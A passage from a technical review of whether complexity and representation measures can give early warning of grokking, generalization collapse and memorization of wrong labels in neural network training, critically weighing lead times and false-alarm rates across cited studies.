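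Other measures change at different points in training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tracked the critical dimension, which is found by randomly reducing a network's activations to fewer dimensions. It is the number of dimensions at which flat boundaries have an even chance of separating the answers. Across three grokking tasks, it fell gradually from early in training. On test inputs, about 5 to 50 per cent of the total fall came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and network. Computing the critical dimension requires the correct labels but not knowledge of the network's algorithm. The next section covers whether signals like this can predict grokking.

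Complexity can increase again after a network has generalized. By then, its loss is close to zero and weight decay drives most of the remaining change. According to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), weight decay then spreads the solution over more frequencies. Any of the 56 frequencies available with the prime 113 can contribute to the answer, and using more of them keeps the sum of squared weights small. For example, one weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum, but two weights of 0.5 add only 0.5. Weight decay, which earlier helped to remove the memorized answers, can thus increase the number of directions in use without reducing accuracy.

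### Anti-grokking

The networks described so far moved from a bad solution to a good one. In a training failure the reverse happens, and it also happens in a few small networks if training continues for long enough. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained one network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, without weight decay, for ten million steps. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent. In a transformer trained on modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97 to 68 per cent. Both final accuracies are well above chance, which is 10 per cent for digits and under 1 per cent for the addition task, although the abstract describes a return to chance. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in both networks, so it did not reveal the decline.

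Most of the complexity measures tried on the digit network also showed little. Local circuit complexity, which measures how much a network's outputs change when a tenth of its weights are set to zero, tracked the original grokking but stayed nearly flat through the collapse. The total size of the weights grew throughout, including during grokking, which again makes it a poor guide to whether a network has found a simple rule. Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, kept rising during the collapse much as it had before the network generalized.

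Prakash and Martin found a signal in what they call correlation traps. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compute the strength of each direction in the shuffled matrix. This matrix should look random, and random matrix theory gives the range in which the strengths should fall. A trap is a direction whose strength is far above that range. A few very large weights can produce a trap, and in the collapsed digit network one weight had reached about −14.8 while most stayed near zero. The first layer had no traps at the earlier stages and an average of 7.5 after the collapse. The check needs neither training nor test data, so it is useful when developers lack a good test set.

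It is less clear that traps would make a good alarm. In a comparison run with weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly, but the first layer still developed two traps and the second layer one. An alarm set to go off at the first trap would have gone off in this run as well as in the one that collapsed. A second signal, an exponent that describes how the strengths of a matrix's directions are distributed, is also questionable as an alarm because reports of its timing differ. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin's earlier paper on the digit network, reports that the exponent fell below its critical value of 2 just before and during the collapse, while the 2026 paper reports that it fell just after accuracy dropped. In the addition network, the exponent rose instead.

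How often the collapse occurs is also uncertain. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) followed 20 runs on modular arithmetic for 20,000 passes through the data, five at each of four strengths of weight decay. Four of the runs lost their accuracy. The failures had no simple relation to the strength of weight decay, and which runs failed depended on the random seed. Testing for false alarms requires a set like this, with both failed and healthy runs under the same recipe.

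The digit experiment is also weakened by its unusual training setup. Chou and colleagues re-examined an earlier example of grokking on MNIST and concluded that a similar setup had created the delay. It multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The network ended at about 80 per cent accuracy, although a much simpler method reaches nearly 98 per cent on the task. With ordinary initial weights and the full data, the delay disappeared. Prakash and Martin's digit network also trained on 1,000 images, and its initial weights were multiplied by eight, so its collapse may have little bearing on normal training. Modular addition is a better case, since Chou and colleagues found gradual, genuine improvement in the representations networks learn on that task.

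### What the traces can establish

The best-supported finding is that compressed size at the end of training distinguishes networks that have only memorized from networks that have found the rule. It did so on all four operations in the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues. Effective rank distinguishes them less reliably, because Truong's network with a rank of 42 was right 99 per cent of the time.

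The timing is much less suited to early warning. Compressed size falls while the network generalizes, and effective rank may take another 10,000 steps or more to settle. A team that waited for a low rank before trusting a network would still think it was memorizing long after it had learned to add. Accuracy on held-out questions would have shown this sooner and with far less computation.

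## Detection tests: lead time and false alarms in grokking runs

Several researchers have looked for quantities that change earlier than compressed size or effective rank, and have turned them into alarms for grokking. Because grokking is a welcome event, a successful alarm would show that an internal signal can come before a change in behaviour, but not that the same signal can detect a network going wrong. Most of the signals also measure something other than complexity. In these tests, a false alarm is one that goes off in a run that doesn't generalize before training ends.

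### The order of two gradient steps

Training a network on a batch of examples A and then on a batch B usually gives slightly different weights from training on B first. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, built an alarm on the size of this difference, the commutator defect:

defect = distance between the two results / (length of step A × length of step B)

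A network with a single weight, starting at w = 2 and trained with a step size of 0.1, shows how the defect is calculated. The loss on A is w²/2 and the loss on B is 3(w − 1)²/2. A step on A moves the weight to 1.8, and a step on B then moves it to 1.56. In the opposite order, the weight goes to 1.7 and then to 1.53. The results differ by 0.03, and dividing by the product of the two initial step lengths, 0.2 and 0.3, gives a defect of 0.5. If both losses were straight slopes, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero, so the defect measures the curvature of the loss, not complexity itself. An earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), compares the effect of order to walking on a sphere, where going east and then north leads to a different place from going north and then east.

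Xu's alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed floor of 20. Xu tested it on small transformers trained on two tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply each bracket in a string is nested, after training on only 50 strings. A run counted as grokking once test accuracy was at least 98 per cent for three checks in a row.

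The alarm came before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did. The other SCAN run grokked with no alarm. In the slowest run on each task, the alarm came in the first 5 per cent of the time to grokking.

Xu fitted a formula to the SCAN runs, where t is the step at which a run groks:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

Xu takes the exponent above 1 to mean that slower runs get proportionally more warning. But beyond about t = 39,000, the formula gives a lead longer than the whole run up to grokking, so it cannot be extrapolated past that point. The slowest SCAN run, which is already in that range, grokked at step 115,000 with a lead of 112,000 steps, but the formula gives about 140,000.

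The exponent also provides little information about the alarm. An alarm that goes off at step 1,000 of every run, whatever the network is doing, would have a lead of 1,000 steps in a run that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps in a run that groks at step 100,000. A formula of the same kind through those two points has an exponent of 1.17.

The alarm also cannot be used to predict when a run will grok. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate set it off at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Three Dyck runs with the same learning rate set it off at step 200 and grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The measured lead time depends on how onset is defined. When Xu counted the first step with 95 per cent accuracy as grokking, the mean lead for those three Dyck runs fell from about 4,700 steps to 800.

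An alarm this early might only mark the start of memorization. A network changes a great deal while it fits its training set, and in grokking that always happens before generalization. Runs that memorize but never grok could show whether the alarm is responding to memorization alone. Xu did six such runs, without weight decay, and reports no false positives, but this only means that none of the six grokked. Xu does not report how many of them set off the alarm, but does report that in modular arithmetic the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well past the tenfold growth the alarm rule requires. If the defect also passed the rule's floor of 20, those runs would all be false alarms.

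Xu found a more specific sign on the Dyck task. Shortly before grokking, the difference between the two orders lined up two to three times as strongly with the directions the network was using to learn as with random directions. This did not happen in the runs without weight decay. Xu did not turn it into an alarm, so it has no lead time or false alarm rate yet.

Xu also altered the training updates to test whether curvature helps cause grokking. On the Dyck task, one push in a direction that increases the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. Removing the part of each update that lay outside the main directions of learning delayed grokking to about step 4,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push stopped the network from grokking within the training budget, while milder, repeated noise sped up grokking somewhat. In modular arithmetic, increasing the defect had no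 effect.

Removing part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This is weak evidence that the defect itself matters, because a network that loses part of every update could learn more slowly for many reasons.

### An alarm with its false alarms counted

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms. Every two steps, they recorded the probability that a network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training questions, and summarized the spread of these values with 19 numbers. For each window of 500 steps, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next summary from recent ones. The residual is the size of the rule's error relative to the values. It is low when the network's answers drift steadily and high when they change in a way the linear rule cannot predict.

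The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues tested it on small transformers learning modular addition. Five runs grokked, which they defined as reaching 99 per cent test accuracy, and twelve did not within 6,000 steps. They left out runs in which strong weight decay caused early generalization.

They first measured how well the residual ranked the runs, using the AUROC, the same scale as in the honey bee study, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.93, meaning that when each grokking run was paired with each of the other runs, the grokking run had the higher score in 56 of the 60 pairs. But an alarm needs a threshold, and every threshold they reported had a serious drawback.

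| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle row shows the chosen rule, which has an 80 per cent detection rate and a 50 per cent false alarm rate. With so few runs, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 28 to over 99 per cent for detection and from 21 to 79 per cent for false alarms. The median lead could be anywhere from 142 to 2,426 steps. The median also excludes an alarm that went off after its run had already grokked, and including late alarms lowers it to 574 steps.

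On another set of random seeds, with 5 grokking runs and 11 others, the same rule produced no alarms. Across both sets, it produced alarms before grokking in 4 of 10 grokking runs (40 per cent) and false alarms in 6 of 23 others (26 per cent). That is a small difference to base a decision on.

A simpler measure, the overall size of the weights, scored 0.98 at separating grokking runs from the rest in a pool of 22, while the highest residual in each run scored 0.41, slightly worse than chance. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with the earlier 0.93, because they scored the runs differently. Whether a run grokked depended heavily on weight decay, which the researchers set before training. Eight runs without it reached an average test accuracy of 33 per cent, and eight with a weight decay of 1 reached 99.9 per cent, so one could have predicted most of these outcomes from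 the settings alone.

The residual does seem to pick out a real change. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the weights during high-residual windows, accuracy moved about three times as much as when they added the same noise during low-residual windows. But halving the learning rate whenever the alarm went off gave no reliable speed-up, and it stopped one run in ten from grokking, while halving it at a fixed or random step never stopped a run from grokking.

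### How many alarms would be right

In the first set of seeds, 4 of the 11 alarms came before grokking, 6 were false and 1 came too late. The share of correct alarms depends on how common the event is. Here 5 of the 17 runs grokked, but training failures may be much rarer. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 runs go wrong, and that the alarm has the same 80 per cent detection rate and 50 per cent false alarm rate.

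| | Runs | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go wrong | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Stay healthy | 950 | 475 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 515 | 485 |

Only 40 of the 515 alarms, about 8 per cent, would be correct. A team that paused training at every alarm would interrupt half of its healthy runs. Runs without an alarm would fail less often, at about 2 per cent compared with 5 per cent overall. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4 per cent. Measuring a rate that low would take far more than 12 healthy runs.

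### Signals inside the network

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how clearly a network separates the possible answers internally. The method takes the activations just before the output layer for a set of held-out questions and groups them by correct answer. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is then

ILDR = mean squared distance between group centres / mean squared distance from each point to its own centre

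The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In each of eight runs on modular multiplication, it went off 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking, with an average lead of 950. With more training data, the lead disappeared. Golwala attributes this to the network reorganizing and generalizing at almost the same time. But those networks grokked at about step 3,000, and the alarm cannot go off until its baseline is measured at that step, so it could not have come much before grokking.

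Computing the ILDR requires the correct answers to held-out questions, so anyone who can compute it can check accuracy instead. Computing the ratio every 100 steps added about 41 per cent overhead to training. Part of the lead time may be the time accuracy took to climb, because Golwala counted grokking from 95 per cent accuracy. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7 to 99 per cent, where chance is about 1 per cent. A much lower accuracy threshold might have given a similar warning with almost no extra computation. Only two runs failed to grok, both after Golwala cut their learning rate tenfold in response to the alarm, so the false alarm rate in ordinary training is unknown.

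Another candidate is circuit synchronization, the extent to which a network's units settle on the same pattern. It is computed by averaging each unit's activation over all questions with the same answer, finding the strongest frequency in the result, and counting how many units share it. Truong cites a mean lead of about 1,700 steps on modular addition from the first version of Sivasankar's paper. The version that replaced it, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), withdraws the claims that synchronization causes grokking and is the earliest available predictor.

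The new experiments use modular multiplication, where the mean leads were 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps for the primes 59, 97 and 113. Sivasankar no longer treats such a lead as evidence that the measure has detected a general solution. All 179 runs that grokked, across nine tasks, memorized their training set first, and on average memorization preceded grokking by more steps than synchronization did. An alarm set to go off at 99 per cent training accuracy would therefore have preceded grokking in every one of these runs, with a longer average lead, despite containing no information about generalization. Xu's alarm needs to be tested against the same trivial baseline.

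The step at which a network synchronized also poorly predicted when it would grok. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. For the prime 97, predicting the average grokking step for every run would have given a typical error of about 550 steps. Predicting each run's grokking step by adding the average lead to its alarm step would have doubled the error to about 1,100.

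The measure also requires knowledge of the task's mathematics. Sivasankar's main analysis orders the answers to match the structure of multiplication, and with that order synchronization came before grokking in 49 of 60 networks. The same activations showed synchronization before grokking in only 2 of the 60 when the answers were in ordinary numerical order.

Even progress measures designed around the right rule do not always give much warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even. In four runs, they tested versions of the restricted and excluded losses, which had given thousands of steps of warning in modular addition. The restricted loss started to fall only about 50 steps before the test loss. The excluded loss and the share of internal activity that followed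 the correct pattern changed direction only around the time of generalization. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early.

Lin and Wang found an earlier change by briefly altering weight decay. They raised or lowered it for 500 steps, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network grokked. Early in training, the shifts followed no stable pattern. From roughly 4,000 steps before generalization, larger increases in weight decay consistently brought grokking forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. The method cannot serve as an alarm because it requires training ten extra copies from each starting point until they grok, which came to 3,310 copies for one run.

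A measure closer to complexity can also give false alarms. Spectral entropy, a relative of effective rank, is low when a few directions dominate a network's representation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that it falls in transformers as they form the frequencies needed for the general solution. It also fell in a simpler type of network, whose representation became more concentrated but around the wrong structure. That network never formed those frequencies and never grokked.

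### Forecasts fixed in advance

The most demanding tests are in Howe (2026), *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe published the alarm rules and success criteria before collecting the data to test them. To count false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn the target skill.

The first part used 466 grokking runs. A forecaster that combined several internal signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new random seeds of a digit-recognition task, and gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. It lost this lead when Howe altered the training method, because the change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. On a set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster worked with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent or less. Some of these networks had formed the right internal structure but were blocked from generalizing, and they showed more apparent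 progress than networks that were about to grok. Another signal, which needed no labels, had a lead of 34,200 steps in the first analysis. It failed on fresh runs, where it gave false alarms and responded mainly to Howe's changes to training.

The second part examines how induction heads form in small language models. These heads depend on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which looks back at the preceding word or symbol. Howe trained 30 models with identical settings and set the alarm to go off when the score for this component reached 0.10. The models learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. This lead time varied much less than the step at which copying appeared, so the alarm did help to predict when each run would learn to copy. The best rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a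 median warning of only 50 steps.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms in six models that could not learn to copy. Later experiments showed that the fixed gap between the alarm and the ability was partly luck, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A new rule predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it held in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

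Howe also designed a language in which looking at the previous symbol is useful in its own right. On this language, the original alarm went off in all 10 models that could not form induction heads. Requiring some early copying behaviour at the same checkpoint removed all 10 false alarms and still left a median lead of 1,900 steps. The ordinary test runs had not exposed this weakness because nothing in them encouraged the component that looks at the previous symbol to form for another reason.

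This is prospective evidence that an internal signal can predict a change in behaviour, at least in small models. But the signal tracks one component, not the complexity of the whole network, and Howe could choose it only because earlier research had established what comes before induction heads. Most capabilities that worry developers have no such known precursor.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Howe counts no false alarms in 33 runs with the appropriate version of the alarm, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of runs went wrong and the alarm caught every one, nearly two in three alarms would be false.

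## Experiments with wrong labels: complexity as a sign of memorization

Memorizing wrong labels is a training failure, unlike grokking, so experiments with wrong labels can show whether a complexity measure detects a network going wrong. Researchers deliberately mislabel part of the training set and track the network as it trains. If they choose the wrong labels at random, nothing in a mislabelled image predicts its label, so the network can fit that example only by memorizing it. Because the researchers know which labels are wrong, they can count how many the network has memorized at each checkpoint. Ordinary data comes with no list of wrong labels, and the network may also have to memorize unusual images that are labelled correctly.

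### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

Networks usually learn what most examples have in common before they fit the exceptions. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured this in small networks trained on MNIST digits with 40 per cent of the labels wrong. After five passes through the data (epochs), a network still gave the true class for 96 per cent of the mislabelled images. It had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 12, half by epoch 20 and 98 per cent by epoch 200. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 96.5 per cent around epoch 5 and ended at 66 per cent.

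The best time to stop training was therefore about seven epochs before the network had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels. A measure that rises only as memorization proceeds would rise too late to help choose that point.

This order depends on the training method. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, computed every training step from the whole dataset instead of a small batch, and their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, both in modular arithmetic and on MNIST. The networks still learned the arithmetic rule, but fitting the wrong labels obscured it in their outputs. Even with 80 per cent of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights.

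Memorization does not always do harm. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, a 2026 paper, describes networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with a fifth of the labels randomized. At the larger sizes, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting all the randomized labels. An alarm would have correctly signaled memorization in those runs, but stopping training at that point would have left the networks with higher test error.

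### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, used a complexity measure to intervene during training. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions a cloud of internal representations has around one point. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. In a high-dimensional cloud, most of a point's neighbours therefore lie close to the outer edge of the neighbourhood. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours and r_k is the largest, the estimate is

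LID = −1 / average of ln(r_i / r_k)

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm is −0.59 and the LID is about 1.7. For distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the LID is about 8.5.

Ma and colleagues tracked the average LID in the second-to-last layer of image-recognition networks. With correct labels, it fell during training and levelled off. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, it fell less far and then rose while test accuracy dropped. They suggest that training pulls an image of a cat labelled "truck" towards the trucks, where it is an outlier, and that the representation needs extra dimensions to accommodate it.

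Their alarm goes off when the LID is more than two standard deviations above its average over a window of preceding epochs. The method then restores the weights from the previous epoch and changes what the network is trained to output:

target = α × given label + (1 − α) × the network's own prediction

α = exp(−(epoch / total epochs) × current LID / lowest earlier LID)

Halfway through training, with the LID 20 per cent above its lowest value, α is 0.55, so the given label counts for slightly more than half of the target. If the LID had not risen at all, α would still be 0.61. The LID therefore mainly determines when the correction starts, and most of the correction after that comes from how far training has progressed.

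On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method raised final accuracy from 73.5 to 83.4 per cent when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. The best competing correction reached 82.8 per cent. With correct labels, accuracy was unchanged at about 89 per cent.

Because the alarm uses only past epochs, a team could run it during training, unlike most of the progress measures for grokking. But the LID began to rise at roughly the time test accuracy began to fall, so the alarm marks the start of overfitting and gives little or no lead time. Ma and colleagues compared final accuracies and did not report how often the alarm went off when the labels were correct. They also did not compare the method with stopping when accuracy on held-out data was highest.

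Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019) later used the LID to gauge overfitting for a different training method in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*. In *CoLafier*, Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner (2024) applied it to individual examples. They gave a network both the image and its label as input, and wrong labels tended to produce higher LID scores than correct ones.

### The effective rank of the gradients

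An example's gradient shows how its loss changes with each weight, and so how training on that example would adjust the network. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, collected the last layer's gradients for thousands of training images, subtracted their average and computed the effective rank of what remained. This rank rose as networks began to fit wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. On CIFAR-10, its peak averaged 29 when all labels were correct, 63 when 20 per cent were wrong and 97 when 60 per cent were wrong.

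They also checked whether the rank reflects difficult images rather than memorization. Removing one memorized wrong label from the calculation lowered the rank by 0.075 on average, while removing a correctly labelled image with a high loss hardly changed it. That makes memorization a better explanation than difficulty, although a high loss is only a rough sign that an image is difficult.

In five runs with labelling errors made by people, the rank began to rise an average of 29 epochs before test accuracy dropped, with a standard deviation of 13. This lead time can only be calculated after the run ends, because Bathula and Joshi dated the rise from the epoch at which the rank had completed a fifth of its total increase. Every run in which the rank rises passes this mark, including runs with correct labels. A fixed limit on the rank between 29 and 63 might separate clean from noisy runs, but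 a team would first have to calibrate it on the same network and data. In a vision transformer, the lead time also depended more on the chosen thresholds.

### An information budget for memorization

Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses, each with a criterion for success, before their main experiment. They then trained 89 small networks on MNIST, with the share of wrong labels ranging from 0% to 100%. They kept the protocol in their own records, not in a public registry.

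Three of the hypotheses concern an information budget, which splits the entropy of a network's average prediction into four parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average uncertainty + signal + memorization + heterogeneity

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the ten digits, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The signal term is the information a prediction contains about the true class. The memorization term is the information it contains about the given label once the true class is known. Heterogeneity is the remaining variation in predictions between images with the same true class and given label. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, a network that had memorized every label would have a signal term of 0.326 and a memorization term of 0.674. After 200 epochs, the networks averaged 0.325 for signal and 0.627 for memorization.

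The memorization term is specific to memorization. At the end of training, it was 86 to 94 per cent of its maximum possible value on the training images. On test images with newly drawn wrong labels, it was at most about 3 per cent, which is the size of error expected from a finite sample. Chance matches also affect it less than they affect a simple count of matched wrong labels. When 40 per cent of the digits carried the label of the next digit, networks matched 21 per cent of the wrong labels after one epoch, but 19 per cent would have matched by chance, and the memorization term was close to zero.

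The term cannot work as an early warning in practice because computing it requires the true labels. Anyone who has the true labels can count the memorized labels directly and correct for chance, and Baygorrea and Gomes found that this count contains nearly the same information.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The terms of the budget add up | supported |
| The memorization term exceeds chance on training images but not on test images | supported |
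| The memorization term rises with the count of memorized labels | supported |
| Stopping at the peak of statistical complexity beats stopping at the end or when the loss levels off | supported |
| With all labels wrong, the type of noise affects what networks learn | supported |
| Two measures of how much predictions vary peak during memorization | not supported |
| Statistical complexity detects wrong labels about as well as established scores | not supported |
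| The timing of the peak survives changes to the formula and to the scale of the outputs | not supported |
| Repeated runs follow similar paths of entropy and distance from uniform | not supported |
| Statistical complexity stops separating noisy from clean runs after all labels are fitted | not testable |

The outcomes are not equally informative. The test of the first hypothesis only checks the code, and the stopping rules in the fourth were easy to beat because they lost 12 to 66 percentage points of accuracy. The last hypothesis could not be tested because no network with wrong labels fitted all of those labels.

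### Statistical complexity and confidence

Statistical complexity comes from physics. For a single prediction it is

complexity = entropy × distance from uniform

where the distance is the squared difference between the prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It describes the shape of a prediction, not the intricacy of the computation behind it. The table gives its value when one digit has the stated probability and the other nine share the rest equally.

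| Highest probability | Entropy | Distance from uniform | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Complexity is zero when the network gives every class equal probability, because the distance is zero, and when it gives one class all the probability, because the entropy is zero. As a network becomes more confident during training, its average complexity must therefore rise and then fall, whether it is learning to recognize digits or memorizing wrong labels.

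None of the ten hypotheses predicted what the peak would coincide with, so the timings below are exploratory. They are in epochs, averaged over ten runs at each rate.

| Wrong labels | Complexity peak | Best test accuracy | 10% memorized | 50% memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 109.1 | – | – |
| 20% | 3.7 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
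| 80% | 31.8 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 |

When up to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, complexity peaked six or seven epochs before the network had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels. When 60 or 80 per cent were wrong, it peaked well after that point, close to the epoch at which average confidence reached about 0.6. The peak therefore comes too late to serve as a warning when the data are worst. Complexity also peaked in all ten runs with correct labels, so a peak alone doesn't show whether a network will memorize errors.

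The best evidence that the peak depends on confidence comes from rescaling a network's outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant changes the network's confidence but not its preferred answers, so the number of memorized labels stays the same. When Baygorrea and Gomes doubled or halved the outputs, the peak typically moved by between 1 and 21.5 epochs, depending on the noise rate. The peak also depends on how confidence varies across images. If every image had the same confidence, the peak would come at a confidence of 0.76, much later than it did.

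Stopping training at the peak reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at the two lower noise rates, but by 31 points at 60 per cent noise and 60 points at 80 per cent. When accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with equally unreliable labels was used to decide when to stop, the loss was no more than 2 points at any noise rate. This method requires no internal measure and no labels known to be correct.

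Statistical complexity was no better at finding individual wrong labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its average over the first 50 epochs scored 0.71 with 20 per cent of the labels wrong and 0.40 with 80 per cent wrong. The number of times the predicted class changed between epochs scored 0.93 and 0.66 at the same two rates. The ordinary loss on the given label, averaged over only the first ten epochs, scored at least 0.98 at every rate from 20 to 80 per cent.

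Baygorrea and Gomes then trained another 280 networks, varying the dataset, the type of noise and the training method. With random wrong labels, the results were similar. With pair-flip noise, in which every mislabelled example gets the label of the next class, complexity peaked in the first or second epoch at every noise rate. The peak still came before memorization, but its timing was what one would expect with correct labels, so it could not serve as a warning. Stopping training at the peak lost 4 to 5 points.

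These extra runs also provided late evidence on the previously untestable hypothesis. Networks trained with SGD did fit every wrong label, and their average complexity still separated them perfectly from networks trained on correct labels, though some of the gap reflects different training times. A level of complexity that persists might help diagnose a finished network, but it comes far too late to warn of a failure during training.

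### Loops in the activations

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, studied the shape of the cloud of points formed by a network's activations. Their method, persistent homology, joins all points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, loops appear and later fill in. The total persistence is the sum of the ranges of distance over which the loops last.

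They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a quarter or a half of the labels selected for random replacement, then compared equal numbers of correctly and wrongly labelled training images. They detected no difference in persistence between the two groups at epoch 10. At epoch 50, the mislabelled group's persistence was 29 per cent higher at the lower noise setting and 37 per cent higher at the other.

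Doubling every activation would double the persistence without changing the cloud's shape, so Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ratios that do not depend on scale. The ratios were still 23 to 46 per cent higher for the mislabelled group. At that point, the networks gave the assigned wrong label for only 7 to 11 per cent of the mislabelled images and gave the original label for 71 to 79 per cent.

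Memorization had probably already begun, even though this looks like an early sign. The remaining 10 to 22 per cent of predictions were spread over eight other classes, roughly 1 to 3 per cent each. If the networks had memorized nothing, they should have predicted the assigned wrong label no more often than any of these. The comparison covers only epochs 10, 25 and 50, so it does not show how far ahead a warning would come. It also requires a list of the wrong labels, so it is not usable as an alarm.

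Other controls weaken the case for loops in particular. When Sun and colleagues compared each group with random clouds that had the same spread within each class, the excess persistence no longer differed between the groups. The average size of the activations also tracked the amount of noise in the data more closely than persistence did. Averaged over five set-ups, it explained 94 per cent of the differences in noise level between runs at epoch 10, compared with 91 per cent for persistence and 61 per cent for one version of persistence with scale removed.

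On CIFAR-10, persistence in noisy runs overtook persistence in clean runs at epoch 30, or at epoch 20 with scale removed. It never did so on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### Separating memorization from confidence

Networks grow more confident whether their labels are correct or wrong, so runs with clean labels serve as a control. In these runs, the LID fell and stayed low, and the effective rank of the gradients peaked at less than half the value it reached with 20 per cent wrong labels. Both measures therefore respond to something beyond rising confidence, most likely the fitting of wrong labels. Neither depends on the overall scale of the activations or gradients it is computed from. Statistical complexity also peaks in clean runs and changes when the outputs are rescaled, so it mainly measures confidence. The size of the activations at epoch 10 already reflects how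 noisy the labels are, before the network has memorized many of them.

The choice of layer also matters. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained with correct and with noisy labels by checking whether images that were close neighbours in one network were also neighbours in the other. In large networks, moderate noise left the hidden layers almost unchanged, but the final outputs differed clearly. A measure taken only from the hidden layers of large networks could therefore miss much of the memorization. The rise in LID in the second-to-last layer shows that hidden layers can reveal memorization, but the two experiments used different networks and measures.

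### Random noise and real labelling errors

Most of these experiments assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. Luo and colleagues call this an "abstract approximation" and give the example of untrained labellers who cannot tell certain species apart. But people make more mistakes on ambiguous images, and they repeat the same mistakes.

When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a randomly chosen incorrect one, test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Each label ruled out the correct class, so the networks learned to avoid it. When they drew the labels from all ten classes, including the correct one, accuracy stayed at chance.

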